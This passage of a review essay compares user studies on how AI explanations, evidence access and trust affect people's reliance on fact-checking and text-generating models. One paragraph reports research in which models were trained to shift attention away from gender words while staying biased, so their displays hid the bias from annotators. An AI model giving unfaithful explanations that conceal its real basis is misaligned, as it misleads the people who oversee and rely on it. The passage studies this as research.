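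Whether a single explanation or the paragraphs help people more depends on the model's accuracy. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, the explanation would help more whenever the model was right on more than about 70 percent of claims. With a model that was right on 95 percent, people would judge 84 percent of claims correctly with the explanation and 78 percent with the paragraphs, but with the explanation they would still accept about two thirds of the model's errors. A better model could therefore raise people's overall accuracy with explanations without making them any better at noticing its mistakes. In practice the percentages would probably change, since a better model's errors may be harder to spot.

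### Explanations beside accessible evidence

Warren and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 crowd workers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Workers could open two evidence documents and had up to five minutes per claim. They then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

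One group received an explanation of the verdict, a second received a CLUE explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third received only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

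The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts, whether these were right or wrong. The explanations therefore did not measurably increase over-reliance or improve judgement. The study was large enough to detect a medium effect with 90 percent probability, so it could have missed a small one.

Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. In the group without explanations, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that had them. Over-reliance did not rise significantly, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the relevant parts of the documents. Several participants said they noticed errors when an explanation did not match the evidence.

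### Why the two results differ

These experiments don't show that access to evidence prevents over-reliance, because they differ in too many other ways, most importantly in their comparison groups. All of Warren and colleagues' participants saw the model's verdict, so the study isolates the effect of adding an explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people without help saw neither a verdict nor an explanation. The fall from 49 to 35 percent could therefore come partly or entirely from the verdict rather than the explanation.

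The answers available to participants also matter. Participants who doubted ChatGPT's verdict had to choose the opposite one. In *Show me the evidence*, people could ask for more research, so they could avoid a wrong verdict without working out the right one. They often did, and they also declined more than a quarter of the correct verdicts.

Warren and colleagues' model was wrong half the time and often displayed a low certainty, which gave people more reason and more chances to doubt it. ChatGPT was wrong on only about a fifth of the claims and showed no certainty percentage. Warren and colleagues' participants also had only two documents to check, which is easier than checking the ten paragraphs, averaging 188 words each, that Si and colleagues' workers had. This may help explain why those workers still accepted 57 percent of ChatGPT's errors when they had the paragraphs beside the explanation.

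To find out which difference matters, researchers could vary the number of documents and the share of wrong verdicts in one experiment and include a group that sees only the verdict. Based on the results so far, an explanation seems less risky when readers can quickly compare it with the evidence it cites.

An attention display has an advantage over a written explanation without sources because it contains the evidence. But it selects that evidence by weight, so it may omit a low-weight passage that contradicts a wrong verdict. The reader then has nothing to compare the verdict with. By contrast, both documents in Warren and colleagues' study were available regardless of what the explanation cited.

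### Trust and behaviour

Developers sometimes ask people how much they trust a system instead of measuring how they use it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) found in *PaperTrail* that trust and use can differ, in a study of 26 researchers and engineers from NASA. The participants edited two texts that a language model had written about scientific papers on Mars missions. They used a system with ordinary source citations for one text and PaperTrail for the other. PaperTrail breaks the model's answers into separate claims, matches each to claims and evidence in the papers, and marks unsupported claims and points the model left out.

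Average trust in the language model was lower with PaperTrail, at 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.22 with ordinary citations. The researchers measured reliance by how little people changed the draft:

reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / number of words in the longer version),

ignoring common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the person left the text as it was. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, which is no significant difference. People had become more sceptical but kept about as much of the model's text.

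Time pressure may explain part of this. Participants had about 20 minutes per text, and more than half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that the deadline made them depend on the AI more than they otherwise would have. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the simpler system.

Another weakness of the reliance measure is that someone who checks a correct sentence and leaves it alone gets the same score as someone who never checks it. One participant made no edits but questioned the system to verify its answers, and the formula counts this as complete reliance. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also did not measure whether the final texts contained fewer errors. The study therefore shows that lower trust need not lead to more editing, but it does not show that people ignored the additional information.

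*Show me the evidence* found that people who reported more trust used the model's verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.43 across all participants. But it also reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. These results are hard to reconcile because average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the paper's conclusions about trust are less reliable than its counts of accepted verdicts.

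In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 lay readers check statistical claims with both AI tools and manual ones, such as a table browser and a chart builder. Trust in the AI grew when several tools agreed and fell when its outputs were inconsistent. This is sensible, although AI tools that share a model or dataset can also share an error. The study had no comparison group and does not show that the readers' trust matched the tools' accuracy.

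### Varying faithfulness while the display looks the same

None of these experiments isolates the effect of faithfulness. That would require comparing faithful and unfaithful explanations that look alike.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) came closest, in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. Their participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with a classifier's help. In each tweet, some participants saw four words highlighted that the classifier had relied on, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. Each of these three versions was tested with three classifiers, which were 97, 76 and 3 percent accurate, making nine conditions. The study had usable answers from 286 participants.

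The researchers also checked that the explanations differed in faithfulness. The classifiers reached their original decision in at least 97 percent of cases when given only the four faithful words, and in 72 to 77 percent when given four random words.

Accuracy affected trust more than the highlights did. When the classifier was 76 percent accurate, random highlights lowered trust but faithful ones did not. When it was 97 percent accurate, both kinds lowered trust. Faithful highlights did not lead people to trust the classifier that was almost always wrong. People's behavior also differed from what they said about their trust. Papenmeier and colleagues counted participants as trusting the system if they changed a correct label to the classifier's wrong one. With the most accurate classifier, each participant had only one chance to do this, so the measure is very noisy.

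The two kinds of highlights had the same format, but the random ones would have looked less sensible. The words that decide whether a tweet is offensive are often insults, while random selections include words like "and". People may have lost trust because the highlights looked absurd, without detecting that they were unfaithful. The study could have distinguished these two causes by highlighting sensible words that the classifier had ignored, such as an insult.

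*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) tested displays closer to that kind. Its models made predictions about people and were biased by gender. When annotators saw ordinary attention weights, they judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions. Other models were trained to shift attention away from the problematic words but remained biased, and annotators who saw their weights judged that gender had influenced none of the predictions. The altered explanations still scored 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, only slightly less than the originals. This is strong evidence that an unfaithful attention display can hide a bias from people. But the displays looked different by design, so the study does not isolate the effect of faithfulness either.

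A perfectly controlled comparison would use two fact-checkers that give the same verdicts and display the same passages, with only one depending on those passages. People would accept the same verdicts from both because the screens would be identical, so faithfulness couldn't affect how they judge a single claim. It could affect how well they predict later verdicts. To test this, researchers could tell participants that the displayed passage had been replaced by one giving a different date, then ask them to predict the new verdict. Most would presumably expect it to change, and they would be right only about the fact-checker that depends on its evidence. None of the studies above tested this for retrieved knowledge.

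### From crowd workers to professionals

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024), 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists judged eight news items before and after seeing a truthfulness rating from a simulated AI system, which was wrong about two of the items. One version showed only the rating, another added highlights and a readability score, and a third added a written explanation.

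The ratings raised the crowd workers' accuracy from 73 to 82 percent, while the journalists' accuracy did not change significantly (88 to 89 percent). With written explanations, crowd workers did almost as well as journalists. Both groups found the explanations useful, but the type of explanation made no difference to the journalists' accuracy. A professional's approval of an explanation is therefore no better evidence that it improves decisions than a crowd worker's approval.

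Journalists followed the two wrong ratings much less often than crowd workers did, so over-reliance figures from crowd workers probably overstate the danger for professionals. But the study divided only 27 journalists among three versions and measured over-reliance on two items. The highlights and explanations also came from people. Schmitt and colleagues describe them as an ideal version of what a future system might produce, so the results do not show how journalists would respond to a real system's explanations.

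The benefits that crowd workers get from explanations are the least likely to carry over to professional fact-checkers. Someone who is right 88 percent of the time has little room to improve on such short tasks, and professionals would open the sources anyway. An attention ranking might save them time, but the image-caption study did not report time saved.

Expertise does not remove every risk, however. The NASA participants were mostly experienced researchers, and they kept about three quarters of the AI's text even when they trusted it less. Fact-checkers working to deadlines could do the same, especially on unfamiliar subjects. An experiment that reflected their work would have to let them search for other sources, include wrong verdicts at a realistic rate, and record the errors they catch and the time they spend.
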